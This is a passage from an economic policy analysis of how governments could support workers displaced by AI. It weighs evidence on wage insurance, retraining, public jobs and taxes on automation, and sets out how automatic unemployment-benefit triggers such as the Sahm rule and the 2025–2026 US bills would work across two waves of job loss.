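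Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Benefits lead some people to search less for work. But when hundreds of people apply for each job, if one person searches less, someone else mostly gets the job instead, so total employment falls less than it would in a boom. The objection gets stronger as hiring recovers, which is a reason to shorten benefits after a wave.

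In the United States, the cost of health insurance also limits how much cash benefits can help. The economist Edwards (2026) calls this cost the main obstacle to long-term unemployment support, because people who keep their employer's plan after a layoff must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, so six months of premiums would cost more than six months of the average unemployment benefit. A temporary premium subsidy should therefore accompany unemployment benefits and end when a person joins a new employer's plan.

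Job-search help is cheap enough to offer to nearly every claimant. In a randomised trial in Nevada after the 2008 financial crisis, the state called in some claimants for an eligibility review and personal job counselling. They drew benefits for about three weeks less than other claimants, and the service cost roughly $200 per person, far less than it saved.

In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and their colleagues varied the share of young job seekers in each town who received intensive help. The help got people into work sooner, but partly at the expense of other local job seekers, especially where the labour market was weak. In a fast wave, counselling may mainly change who gets hired first. It's still worth offering at $200 a person, particularly if it leads people to occupations with unfilled vacancies, but a ministry shouldn't count on the full saving found in Nevada.

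### After a wave: topping up lower pay

The Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in their new jobs, which ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of that pay gap. If a claims adjuster who earned $60,000 takes a job at $44,000, a scheme that pays half the difference gives her $8,000 a year on top of her wage.

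The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which let workers aged 50 and over choose wage insurance instead of mandatory training. The insurance paid up to half of the drop in pay for up to two years. Hyman and colleagues used records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the researchers subtracted the difference at the same age among workers who had applied for trade assistance and been rejected.

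Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner, and there was no sign that they settled for worse jobs. Hyman and colleagues explain that the subsidy makes people more willing to accept low pay, but finding a job sooner offsets this because wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work.

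The programme more than paid for itself. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from extra taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits. It spent $149 on administration and, on the most likely assumption, about $3,000 on subsidies. Slightly more than half of the gain came from paying less in unemployment benefits, which trade-displaced workers could draw for far longer than the usual 26 weeks. Even without that saving, the extra tax would exceed the cost.

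Studies abroad found much smaller effects. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of their lost pay for two years. Its effects were modest, partly because applicants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and few did. Germany covered half of the lost pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second for workers aged 50 and over. When researchers told eligible people about the scheme, take-up barely rose, and the estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Other German studies found minimal effects.

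The rules may explain much of the difference. Germans had to apply before starting the new job, which is easy to miss when an employer wants someone to start right away. In the American programme, more than 30 percent of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. A government copying wage insurance should let people claim after they start work and shouldn't set a short deadline, particularly during a wave, when job searches take longer.

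The results are less certain to hold for millions of people. The American scheme was small, and only about half of eligible workers knew about it. Under a national scheme, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government would cover part of the difference. If the economy could re-employ only a fixed number of people each year, as in Levy Yeyati's queue, one worker's faster return would mean a longer wait for another. Hyman and colleagues found no difference in results between areas with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging, but wage insurance covered only a small part of the workforce in either.

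### What transition insurance would cost

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, October 2026) sets out a costed strategy for protecting workers from AI disruption. Robert Litan is an economist who has proposed forms of wage insurance since the 1980s. Whether such insurance is affordable depends on how many people claim and how much each receives.

In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, Brainard, Litan and Warren (2005) propose paying permanently displaced full-time workers who find a lower-paid job half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for two years. They estimate the cost at $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker, which is enough to pay 700,000 people an average of $5,000 each.

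Suppose AI displaces 4.5 percent of a workforce of 170 million in each of two successive years, and half of those people find lower-paid work and claim $5,000 a year. Once both groups are claiming, the scheme costs about $38 billion a year and the premium has to rise from $25 to about $225. If the claimants come from well-paid office jobs and all reach the $10,000 cap, the cost is $77 billion and the premium $450. A flat premium set in quiet years would cover only a small part of a wave's cost, and the scheme would need permission to borrow or draw on a reserve.

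$38 billion is only about 0.12 percent of GDP. Wage insurance stays relatively cheap because it covers part of a loss, for a limited time, for people who are already earning. But a worker who never finds a job receives nothing, and costs could drop in the worst part of a wave because hardly anyone is being hired.

The original American wage insurance scheme generally excluded people whose new job paid more than about $50,000, which would rule out many displaced professionals. Raising that limit would cost more but would cover workers whose earnings AI is likely to reduce. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also proposes federal wage insurance, along with a minimum national unemployment benefit.

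The Hamilton Project's *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance* proposes adding wage-loss insurance without raising extra revenue, by having workers draw on their own savings accounts while unemployed. This looks riskier during a wave of AI job losses, when a long job search could empty a worker's account before the wage insurance starts.

### Retraining those who stand to gain

Retraining costs more than job-search help and takes longer to pay off, so a government should be more selective about who gets it. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, where applications were assigned almost at random to government investigators, some of whom approved more than others. This let him compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Approval raised cumulative earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Hyman and colleagues report that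 workers received benefits worth about $2.70 for each dollar of net public cost.

Earlier evaluations were much more negative. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation and three before it as grounds for letting the programme expire. Those studies compared participants with other unemployed people who had similar recorded characteristics, but workers whose industry had lost business to imports may have had worse prospects to begin with. The 2012 evaluation also followed people for only four years, and many spent much of that time in training. Hyman's design deserves more weight, though it can't separate the effect of training from that of longer benefits.

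Wage insurance may achieve as much as training with less preparation. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, an older worker who can find a job now should probably take it with a subsidy and leave the training place for someone who can't.

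Training built around particular employers' needs has the best trial results. Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, train them for an industry with vacancies, and help them with problems such as childcare. Earnings rose by just over a tenth to about a third. One of these programmes, WorkAdvance, cost roughly $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, while Year Up, a longer programme for young adults, cost about $28,000. Most participants were low-paid workers trying to move up, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant. Careful screening also makes the programmes hard to expand quickly.

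The most direct evidence on AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 study by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph. It covers 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 and compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other trainees. Exposed workers who aimed for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. The researchers estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that their workers earn more after moving to more AI-intensive work.

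These figures describe people who chose to train, mostly before generative AI spread, so they are weak evidence about training after a mass layoff. They do suggest that teaching everyone to work with AI is a poor default. The gains also came mainly in recent years, when employers were short of staff, which supports training people as hiring recovers. But David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies and found that programmes for the unemployed tend to work better in recessions. Both findings could be true if people do best when they start a course in a slump, while they have few job offers to give up, and finish when employers are hiring again.

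### AI losses only, or any job loss

Each of these programmes needs a rule about who qualifies. Limiting help to people displaced by AI appears to save money and makes it easier to justify a tax on AI companies. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The Century Foundation would extend trade assistance to job losses caused by technology, and would decide who qualifies using a government list of affected occupations and details of each layoff.

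It is difficult to prove that AI caused a layoff. A firm may buy an AI tool, lose a client and reorganise in the same quarter. In testimony to the US Senate, Palagashvili warns against equating task automation with job loss. A list of eligible occupations is quicker to apply than a case-by-case inquiry, but it would include people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI and miss people in jobs the government hadn't yet added.

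In Hyman's study, officials had to use their judgement, and similar workers got different decisions depending on which investigator read the file. Even among workers the programme covered, only about half received any service.

Reserving help for workers displaced by AI also raises a fairness objection. If two bookkeepers lose their jobs in the same week, one to software and one because the employer went bankrupt, both still have rent to pay. The Argument puts it bluntly: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours stronger protection for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) notes that experts and politicians did not fully anticipate earlier economic dislocations, which is a reason to doubt any list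 drawn up in advance.

The objection to covering everyone is cost. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year even in good times. Giving each of them an extra $5,000 would cost $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of GDP, and much of it would go to people who soon find similar work. Money meant for a wave of AI job losses would be used up before the wave began.

A government can limit the cost of extra help by restricting it to people who lost long-held jobs, whether or not AI was the cause. In the three years to the end of 2023, about 2.6 million Americans lost jobs through closures, cutbacks or similar reasons after holding them for at least three years. Giving each of them $5,000 in extra help would cost a little over $4 billion a year. Wage insurance narrows the group further because it pays only people whose earnings have fallen. Job tenure and earnings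 are easier to check than whether AI caused a layoff, so they are the better basis for eligibility in most programmes. Using them does exclude young people with short work histories, who need help getting a first job instead.

### If demand for labour stays low

Benefits and training depend on there eventually being enough jobs. If there aren't, a government can create jobs itself or give an income to people without them. Marinescu's design has a second tier for this case, an income guarantee with less emphasis on getting people into work.

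Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme, and work such as the census. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wants to fund public jobs with a tax on AI providers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* on a bill that would tax tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

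In Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario, about 10 million fewer Americans have jobs. If a public job cost $50,000 a year, including wages, supervision and materials, employing 10 million people would cost $500 billion a year, or about 1.6 percent of GDP. The government would recover some of that through taxes on the wages and reduced spending on benefits. Paying each person $20,000 instead of providing a job would cost $200 billion. A universal payment of $12,000 to every adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 10 percent of GDP, because most of it would go to people who still had jobs.

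Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* opposes universal payments on similar grounds and proposes spending the money on new jobs and a targeted income floor. Public jobs have a weak record of leading to ordinary employment, according to the review by Card and his colleagues. But in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that guaranteed jobs gave long-term unemployed people more income, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. Their trial covered only a few dozen people, so it can't show whether a government could find useful work for millions.

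Because these programmes are hard to end, a government shouldn't start them at full size during the first wave. It could offer public jobs on fixed-term contracts in a few regions, then expand them if vacancies are still scarce after layoffs slow.

### Help that works only if jobs return

Some of the best measures for a temporary shock slow adjustment to a lasting one. Under short-time work, employers cut hours instead of staff and the government replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers credits Germany's version, Kurzarbeit, with helping the country avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. Kurzarbeit keeps people with their current employer. AI Frontiers calls it wage insurance, but that is a different policy, which helps people move to a new employer.

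Subsidising a factory to keep its staff makes sense if orders will return next year, but if AI has permanently replaced a claims department, the same subsidy pays people to wait for work that isn't coming back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied one such subsidy, short-time work, in Italy after 2008. They found that it saved many jobs at first, but weaker firms were more likely to use it, and when the shock lasted it kept workers from moving to more productive employers.

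The same problem affects subsidies for retaining staff, rescue loans for shrinking firms, and long benefits for people waiting for their old employer to rehire them. Retraining carries the opposite risk, because it can take people out of work for a year when their old jobs would have returned in six months. While it is unclear whether the lost jobs will return, a government does better to support the person than the job. A cash benefit or a wage top-up helps in either case and can continue when someone moves to a new employer.

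### Slowing adoption instead of paying for it

A government could also spend less on support by slowing layoffs. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists "brakes" as one of four types of policy, and Anthropic says its own proposals aim to buy time.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make the economic case for slowing automation. In their model, displaced workers take a long time to move to new jobs and can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Firms ignore this and automate too fast, so taxing automation makes the economy more efficient, even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Better benefits weaken the case because they provide some of the money workers can't borrow, but Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation still helps when social insurance is generous.

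Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), which covers the China shock, the decline of routine jobs and trade reform in Colombia. They favour temporary taxes on new technology or trade, with rates that fall over time. If a tax instead ended on a single date, firms might wait for that date and then automate all at once, causing the wave of disruption the tax was meant to prevent.

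Slowing AI adoption delays productivity gains. In Levy Yeyati's adoption formula, halving the speed from 1 to 0.5 cuts peak displacement from 8.75 to about 4.4 percent of the workforce a year, but it also forgoes the equivalent of 2.3 years of AI's full benefit. If AI eventually raises output by 5 percent, the lost output totals about 11.5 percent of one year's GDP, spread over the transition. At a tax rate of 25 percent, the treasury loses almost 3 percent of GDP, about the cost of one wave of support in the earlier debt example.

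Slowing adoption is therefore not a free alternative to spending, though a tax on AI would raise some revenue. It is also hard for a country to do alone, because its firms may lose business to foreign competitors that automate sooner. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, argues in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that neither slowing development nor a universal basic income will work. She wants to reform training and job transitions instead.

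The case for slowing layoffs is strongest when they are about to exceed what the economy can absorb and the government has little room to borrow. A short delay at that point spares people the longest waits for new jobs, but in a year with few layoffs it sacrifices productivity gains and protects hardly anyone. Requiring notice before mass layoffs is a modest first step that gives workers time to search while they're still earning and gives the employment service time to prepare.

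## Writing triggers that start and stop support

After choosing its programmes, a government still has to decide when each should grow or shrink. Legislators can vote on this in every wave of AI job losses, or they can write triggers into law beforehand. Some support needs neither, because spending on it rises automatically as people lose work.

### What automatic stabilisers already do

In a 2012 study, Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated that automatic stabilisers replace 47 percent of the income households lose when unemployment rises in the European Union, and 34 percent in the United States. At those rates, a wave of job losses that cut household pay by 100 billion would leave European households 53 billion worse off and American households 66 billion worse off.

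Replacing income does less to prevent a recession. Economists at the European Central Bank estimated in 2020 that stabilisers in the euro area offset roughly 10 to 30 percent of a typical fall in output. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis found in 2016 that American stabilisers had little effect on swings in output, although they steadied consumption and gave people valuable insurance. The stabilisers mattered more when interest rates were near zero and the central bank couldn't cut further. McKay and Reis concluded in 2021 that the need to steady the economy justifies substantially higher unemployment benefits, but hardly changes how progressive the income tax should be.

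In 2020, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued for adding triggers because interest rates were so low that central banks would have little room to fight the next recession. Governments set tax rates and benefits mostly for reasons other than stabilising the economy, such as fairness, and strengthening the ordinary stabilisers would change taxes and benefits in good years too. Blanchard and Summers therefore preferred triggers for temporary tax cuts or spending. *Recession Ready*, a 2019 book from the Hamilton Project and Equitable Growth, had already worked out several such plans for unemployment benefits, food assistance, public works and cash payments to households.

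Interest rates have risen since then, so central banks have more room to cut rates and that argument is weaker. AI is another reason to use triggers, because a fast wave of job disruption could peak while a legislature was still debating how to respond.

### An American trigger that rarely works

The United States has had a trigger since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme gives extra weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits, if unemployment in their state is high enough. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, a 2019 book chapter by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, lists the conditions.

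| Extra weeks | Condition | Must a state adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Insured unemployment of at least 5 percent, and at least 1.2 times its average in the same period of the last two years | Yes |
| 13 | Insured unemployment of at least 6 percent | No |
| 13 | Total unemployment of at least 6.5 percent, and at least 1.1 times its lowest level in the same period of the last two years | No |
| 7 more | Total unemployment of at least 8 percent, with the same comparison | No |

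The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular unemployment benefits as a share of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers. In 2018, only 28 percent of unemployed Americans were drawing these benefits. At that share, total unemployment would have to reach roughly 18 percent before the insured rate reached 5 percent. More of the unemployed claim benefits in a recession, but the 5 percent threshold is still so hard to reach that nearly all the extensions between 2008 and 2013 came through the optional conditions. States have a reason not to adopt those conditions, because they pay half the cost of Extended Benefits.

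The comparison with earlier years creates a separate problem, because it can end support while jobs are still just as scarce. If unemployment stays at 9 percent for more than two years, it is no longer 1.1 times its earlier level, so the extra weeks stop. The programme also starts late. National unemployment did not reach the 6.5 percent threshold until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

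Congress has filled the gap with emergency laws, but these have also come late. The emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended.

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese would have the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits, drop the trigger's comparison with unemployment in earlier years, and add further extensions at 9 and 10 percent unemployment, bringing the maximum to 73 weeks, including regular benefits. They would also raise weekly payments whenever a state qualifies and get more eligible people to claim benefits.

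### Choosing a statistic

A trigger needs to be based on a number that is published quickly and is hard to manipulate. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are published fastest. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (NELP, 2026), from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, notes that new claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million a week when the pandemic shut workplaces.

Claims can also fail to rise with unemployment, as Equitable Growth reports has happened in 2026. A state that makes benefits harder to get lowers its own claims count, so a trigger based on claims would hold back help where the system is already least generous. The total unemployment rate is a better basis for most triggers because it comes from a household survey that counts jobless people who are looking for work, including new graduates and others who can't claim benefits. However, it misses anyone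 who has stopped looking.

### A high level or a fast rise

A trigger can respond to how high unemployment is or to how quickly it has risen. The best-known rule of the second kind comes from Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, who proposed it in the 2019 book as a way to start cash payments early in a recession. If $\bar{u}_t$ is average unemployment over the latest three months, her indicator is

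$$S_t = \bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar{u}_{t-12}),$$

and the rule signals a recession when $S_t$ reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over three months keeps one odd survey from setting it off.

The Sahm rule had an excellent record until mid-2024, when it signalled a recession that never came, as Fortune (2025) explains. Part of the rise in unemployment came from people joining the labour force faster than employers hired them, not from mass layoffs. The indicator was back at 0.43 in November 2025, close to a second signal. It had dropped to 0.07 by June 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026).

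A slow rise in unemployment never triggers a rule that compares the current rate with its low over the previous twelve months. If unemployment climbs by 0.04 points a month, it is only 0.48 points above that low after a year, and from then on the low rises just as fast, so the gap stops growing. After five years, unemployment would be 2.4 points higher and the rule would still not have fired. This is a serious weakness if AI reduces jobs gradually. A rule based on the level of unemployment would eventually respond, so a law on AI job losses needs both kinds of rule.

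### Setting the threshold

The choice of threshold matters most with two waves. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.5 percent. It rises by a quarter of a point a month to 7 percent, falls by a tenth of a point a month to 5.5 percent, then rises at the original pace to 8 percent and stays there. The table applies several rules to three-month averages, with the actual rate for that month in brackets.

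| Rule | First wave | As unemployment falls | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of half a point | Fires in month 3 (5.25%) | Stops in month 19 (6.1%) | Fires in month 29 (6.5%) |
| Level of 5.5% | Fires in month 5 (5.75%) | Stays on | Already on |
| Level of 6.5% | Fires in month 9 (6.75%) | Stops in month 17 (6.3%) | Fires in month 30 (6.75%) |
| Level of 7.5% | Never fires | Off | Fires in month 34 (7.75%) |
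| Level of 8.5% | Never fires | Off | Never fires |

The 8.5 percent trigger provides no support in either wave, although the second wave pushes unemployment to almost twice its starting level. The half-point rule fires within four months both times, but it would be a poor guide to when support should stop, because the indicator drops below 0.5 while unemployment is still 1.6 points higher than before the first wave.

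A low threshold can keep emergency support on too often. American unemployment has averaged about 5.7 percent since 1948, so a 5.5 percent trigger would have been on for about half of that time. Support that runs that often is an ordinary programme, and the government should budget for it as one. A country where unemployment is usually 7 percent would need higher thresholds than the United States, or thresholds set relative to its own long-run average.

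### National or local figures

Local triggers produce many more false alarms than national ones, though they sound fairer because a wave may hit one region before another. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, tested triggers on simulated work histories that match American data from 1996 to 2019. Six months after the national half-point rule fired, unemployment in individual states was at least one point higher in about half the cases, and it was never lower. When they applied the same rule to each state separately, it often fired where unemployment then stayed flat or fell. Raising the threshold to a full point did not solve this. One reason is that early estimates of state unemployment are rough and statisticians later revise them.

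National figures rarely failed to show a steep rise that state figures showed. This suggests using a national rise to start support everywhere and each state's level to decide how much extra support that state gets. The Hamilton Project's *A Plan to Reform the Unemployment Insurance System* also ties the length of benefits to both state and national rates.

Survey estimates of unemployment would have too much sampling error to support a trigger for each occupation, even though AI may hit particular occupations more than particular places. If a monthly survey reaches 200 people in an occupation with 5 percent unemployment, chance alone will often move the estimate by 1.5 percentage points. A government could use payroll or tax records instead, but those take longer to collect, and employers don't all use the same job titles.

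### How much help, and for how long

Extending benefits did little early in past recessions because few people had been out of work long enough to need the extra weeks. In a simulation of a severe recession by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, even when unemployment peaks, two-thirds of the unemployed have been out of work for less than 26 weeks and only 5 percent for more than 73 weeks. Between 2007 and 2009, annual spending on unemployment benefits rose by $98 billion, and nearly half of that came from ordinary claims. Extensions mattered more later in the downturn, when they added about 0.5 percent of GDP a year.

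A trigger meant to help early should therefore raise weekly payments or cover more people. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese estimate that each extra dollar of weekly benefits raises output by between 50 cents and a dollar when the central bank doesn't offset it, though the evidence is consistent with anything from zero to two dollars. They warn that their whole package might have only a modest effect on the economy, and its main benefit would be to the people who receive it.

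An AI wave could make the length of benefits much more important. The 17-month wait for a new job in Levy Yeyati's congested queue is about 74 weeks, longer than the 73-week maximum that Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose for the worst recessions.

Longer benefits can also slow people's return to work, which matters most when jobs are plentiful. Dynan and colleagues cite a study by Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis that found people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out, and other research showing that benefits should be higher when jobs are scarce. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) used five decades of American trigger rules and found that extensions had minimal economic effects when benefits were already long, as in the years after 2008.

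Support can increase in small steps. In Canada, people can claim 14 to 45 weeks of support, depending on their work history and their region's unemployment rate. A small change in that rate changes a claim by a few weeks at most. With 13-week steps, by contrast, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in unemployment can mean someone gains or loses three months of income.

### Ending support without a cliff

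Economists distinguish between a hard landing, where extra benefits stop for everyone once unemployment drops below the threshold, and a soft landing, where people already receiving them can finish their remaining weeks. Under the emergency law that ended in January 2014, the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to zero at once.

In the two-wave example, suppose the 6.5 percent trigger provides 26 extra weeks. Someone who loses her job in month 8 uses up her regular benefits in month 14 and should have extra benefits until month 20. The trigger switches off in month 17, so with a hard landing she loses the last three months of them. A soft landing lets her keep those months, but someone laid off in month 12 still gets no extension, because his regular benefits last until month 18. Unemployment was higher when he lost his job than when she lost hers.

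One remedy is to set each person's entitlement when they lose their job, and later allow increases but not cuts. Canada sets the number of weeks of benefits at the start of a claim. This approach makes support more predictable for claimants but more expensive for the government, because it keeps paying extensions after the labour market has recovered.

Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold also keeps support from switching on and off repeatedly around a single value. If the 6.5 percent trigger stopped only when the average fell below 6 percent, it would stay on until month 22 in the example. France has used a similar approach since 2023, when it cut the length of unemployment benefits by 25 percent for new claimants. It restores the longer period if unemployment reaches 9 percent or rises by 0.8 points in a quarter, and returns to the shorter one only after three consecutive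 quarters in which neither condition is met.

None of these exits works if unemployment never comes back down. Suppose it stays at 8 percent after the second wave. States would lose Extended Benefits in month 58, about two years after unemployment reached that level, because the existing American rule compares current unemployment with earlier years. Dropping the comparison would fix this, but temporary support could then run for decades without anyone deciding to continue it. A better rule would continue payments after two years and require legislators to vote on whether to replace the extensions with a permanent programme with its own revenue.

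### A second wave before the first payments end

If job losses come in waves, the law has to cover people who are still receiving help when the next wave begins. American law handles this badly because once a state's extended benefits end, they can't restart for at least 13 weeks. A state where unemployment dips to 6.4 percent and then jumps to 7 would go without them for the first three months of the new wave. The delay prevents support from switching on and off repeatedly, but ending benefits at a lower unemployment rate than the one that starts them would do the same without denying anyone help.

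Combining the two kinds of trigger would leave fewer gaps. Suppose a half-point rise in unemployment starts a six-month extension, and a trigger set at 6.5 percent unemployment then takes over. In the example, the early extension runs from month 3 to month 9, when the 6.5 percent trigger fires. In the second wave, the early extension starts in month 29 and the 6.5 percent trigger fires in month 30.

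A cash payment needs more care than a benefit extension because a half-point rule would send it out twice, including to people who never lost a job. If each payment cost 0.7 percent of GDP, like the first in Sahm's plan, two would cost 1.4 percent. A government could limit spending on these payments over any three-year period, then vote if it wanted to spend more. Such a limit would be harder to justify for benefits that go only to people out of work, because later claimants would get less for the same loss.

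Support rules can also penalize people who find a job between waves and then lose it. A former bookkeeper who loses a lower-paid job after eight months may qualify for a new claim based on that job's wage, and receive less than if she had stayed unemployed. She should be able to keep the higher payment from her old claim until the weeks left on that claim run out, so that taking the job doesn't leave her worse off.

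### People whom the unemployment rate misses

Every rule so far depends on displaced workers looking for another job. In a group of 1,000 adults with 592 working and 28 unemployed, the unemployment rate is 4.5 percent. If 20 of the workers lose their jobs and look for new ones, the rate rises to 7.7 percent. If all 20 give up looking, it rises only to 4.7 percent and none of the triggers fires. The triggers also miss young people who never enter the labour force because employers aren't hiring, and the shortfall in white-collar hiring suggests there may be some.

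Most existing triggers would fail in the worst scenario from Dynan and colleagues. Unemployment rises by only about 0.07 percentage points a year, so the half-point rule never fires. If unemployment starts at 4.5 percent, a 6.5 percent trigger fires only after thirty years, when 6 percent fewer people are working.

The employment rate, which is the share of adults who have a job, falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work. In the example with 1,000 people, it falls from 59.2 to 57.2 percent either way. Restricting it to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of an ageing population, but a government would then need a separate measure for people in their early twenties. The rate's main weakness is that it also falls when people choose to study or care for children. It works well as a second condition for starting support, or as a check before ending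 it. For example, if unemployment had fallen but the employment rate hadn't recovered, a government could continue support until it did.

Hiring should give an earlier warning because employers often stop recruiting before they lay people off. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues suggest studying triggers that combine unemployment with job vacancies. But hiring also falls when interest rates rise or when fewer workers quit, which leaves fewer positions to refill. A hiring trigger in 2026 might have paid out for a slump that AI only partly caused. Such a trigger would be better suited to starting cheap measures, such as job-search help for new graduates.

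A rising share of long-term unemployed people is a sign that jobs aren't coming back, so it could trigger retraining or public jobs after the first benefits have been running for a while. It comes too late to trigger emergency help, because by then many people have already been out of work for six months.

Labour's share of national income moves too slowly and irregularly to trigger income support. It often rises early in a recession, because profits fall faster than wages, and statisticians revise it for years. It could still guide slower decisions about taxes and ownership.

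### False alarms and late data

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what spending the trigger starts. When Sahm's rule fired in mid-2024, about 1.5 million Americans had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. Giving each of them 13 extra weeks of benefits at about $385 a week would have cost $7.5 billion. Cash payments to everyone, worth 0.7 percent of GDP, would have cost about $200 billion. A sensitive trigger makes sense for benefit extensions, which hardly anyone uses when jobs are plentiful. For payments to everyone, legislators should demand stronger evidence, such as unemployment rising while employment falls.

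Data delays make a rule slower to react. The United States normally publishes unemployment figures early in the following month, so a rule triggered by month 3's figures takes effect in month 4, and people may wait weeks longer if benefit offices have to reprogram their computers. Hiring figures take about a month longer than unemployment figures.

The data a trigger relies on are sometimes missing. The St. Louis Fed lists no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey. A well-written law would name a substitute, such as the average of the available months or a separate statistic from payroll records.

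Measuring AI's part in job losses is even harder. CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Connecticut has ordered a study that will include ways to track AI layoffs, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Better figures would help officials decide which programmes to run, but a trigger that required proof that AI caused the losses would nearly always be late.

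### The proposals of 2026

The most detailed new proposal is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft bill that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released in October 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The federal government would pay the full cost of extensions. The draft builds on an earlier bill, according to *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

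That earlier bill also set triggers below 8.5 percent unemployment. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, lists 13 extra weeks of benefits when state or national unemployment reaches 5.5 percent, or when the national rate has risen by half a point. The extension grows to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. These weeks are added to at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, so the maximum would be at least 78 weeks.

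In the two-wave example, this schedule gives 13 extra weeks of benefits from month 3 and 26 from month 9. It drops back to 13 in month 17, then rises to 26 in month 30 and 39 in month 34. Workers would get substantial help in both waves without the schedule reaching its 52-week level. In the summer of 2024, the half-point condition would have extended benefits in every state, a false alarm with a modest cost.

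The 2025 bill also fixed several faults in Extended Benefits. It abolished the 13-week lockout, let people finish their remaining weeks after a trigger switched off, and protected those whose new claim would be worth less than their old one. It created an allowance of $250 a week for people outside the insurance system, including new entrants and the self-employed, which could last longer when unemployment was high. But every trigger still depended on unemployment, so the allowance wouldn't be extended for young people who had given up looking for work.

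The 2026 version adds Transition Wages, which Blake describes as up to 26 more weeks of support for displaced workers who retrain. She also cites a report that income support could last up to two years during retraining. She thinks the bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans control the Senate. If passed as drafted, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would let states wait until January 2028 to adopt its new minimum standards for regular benefits, which would be late for a fast wave that began in 2027.

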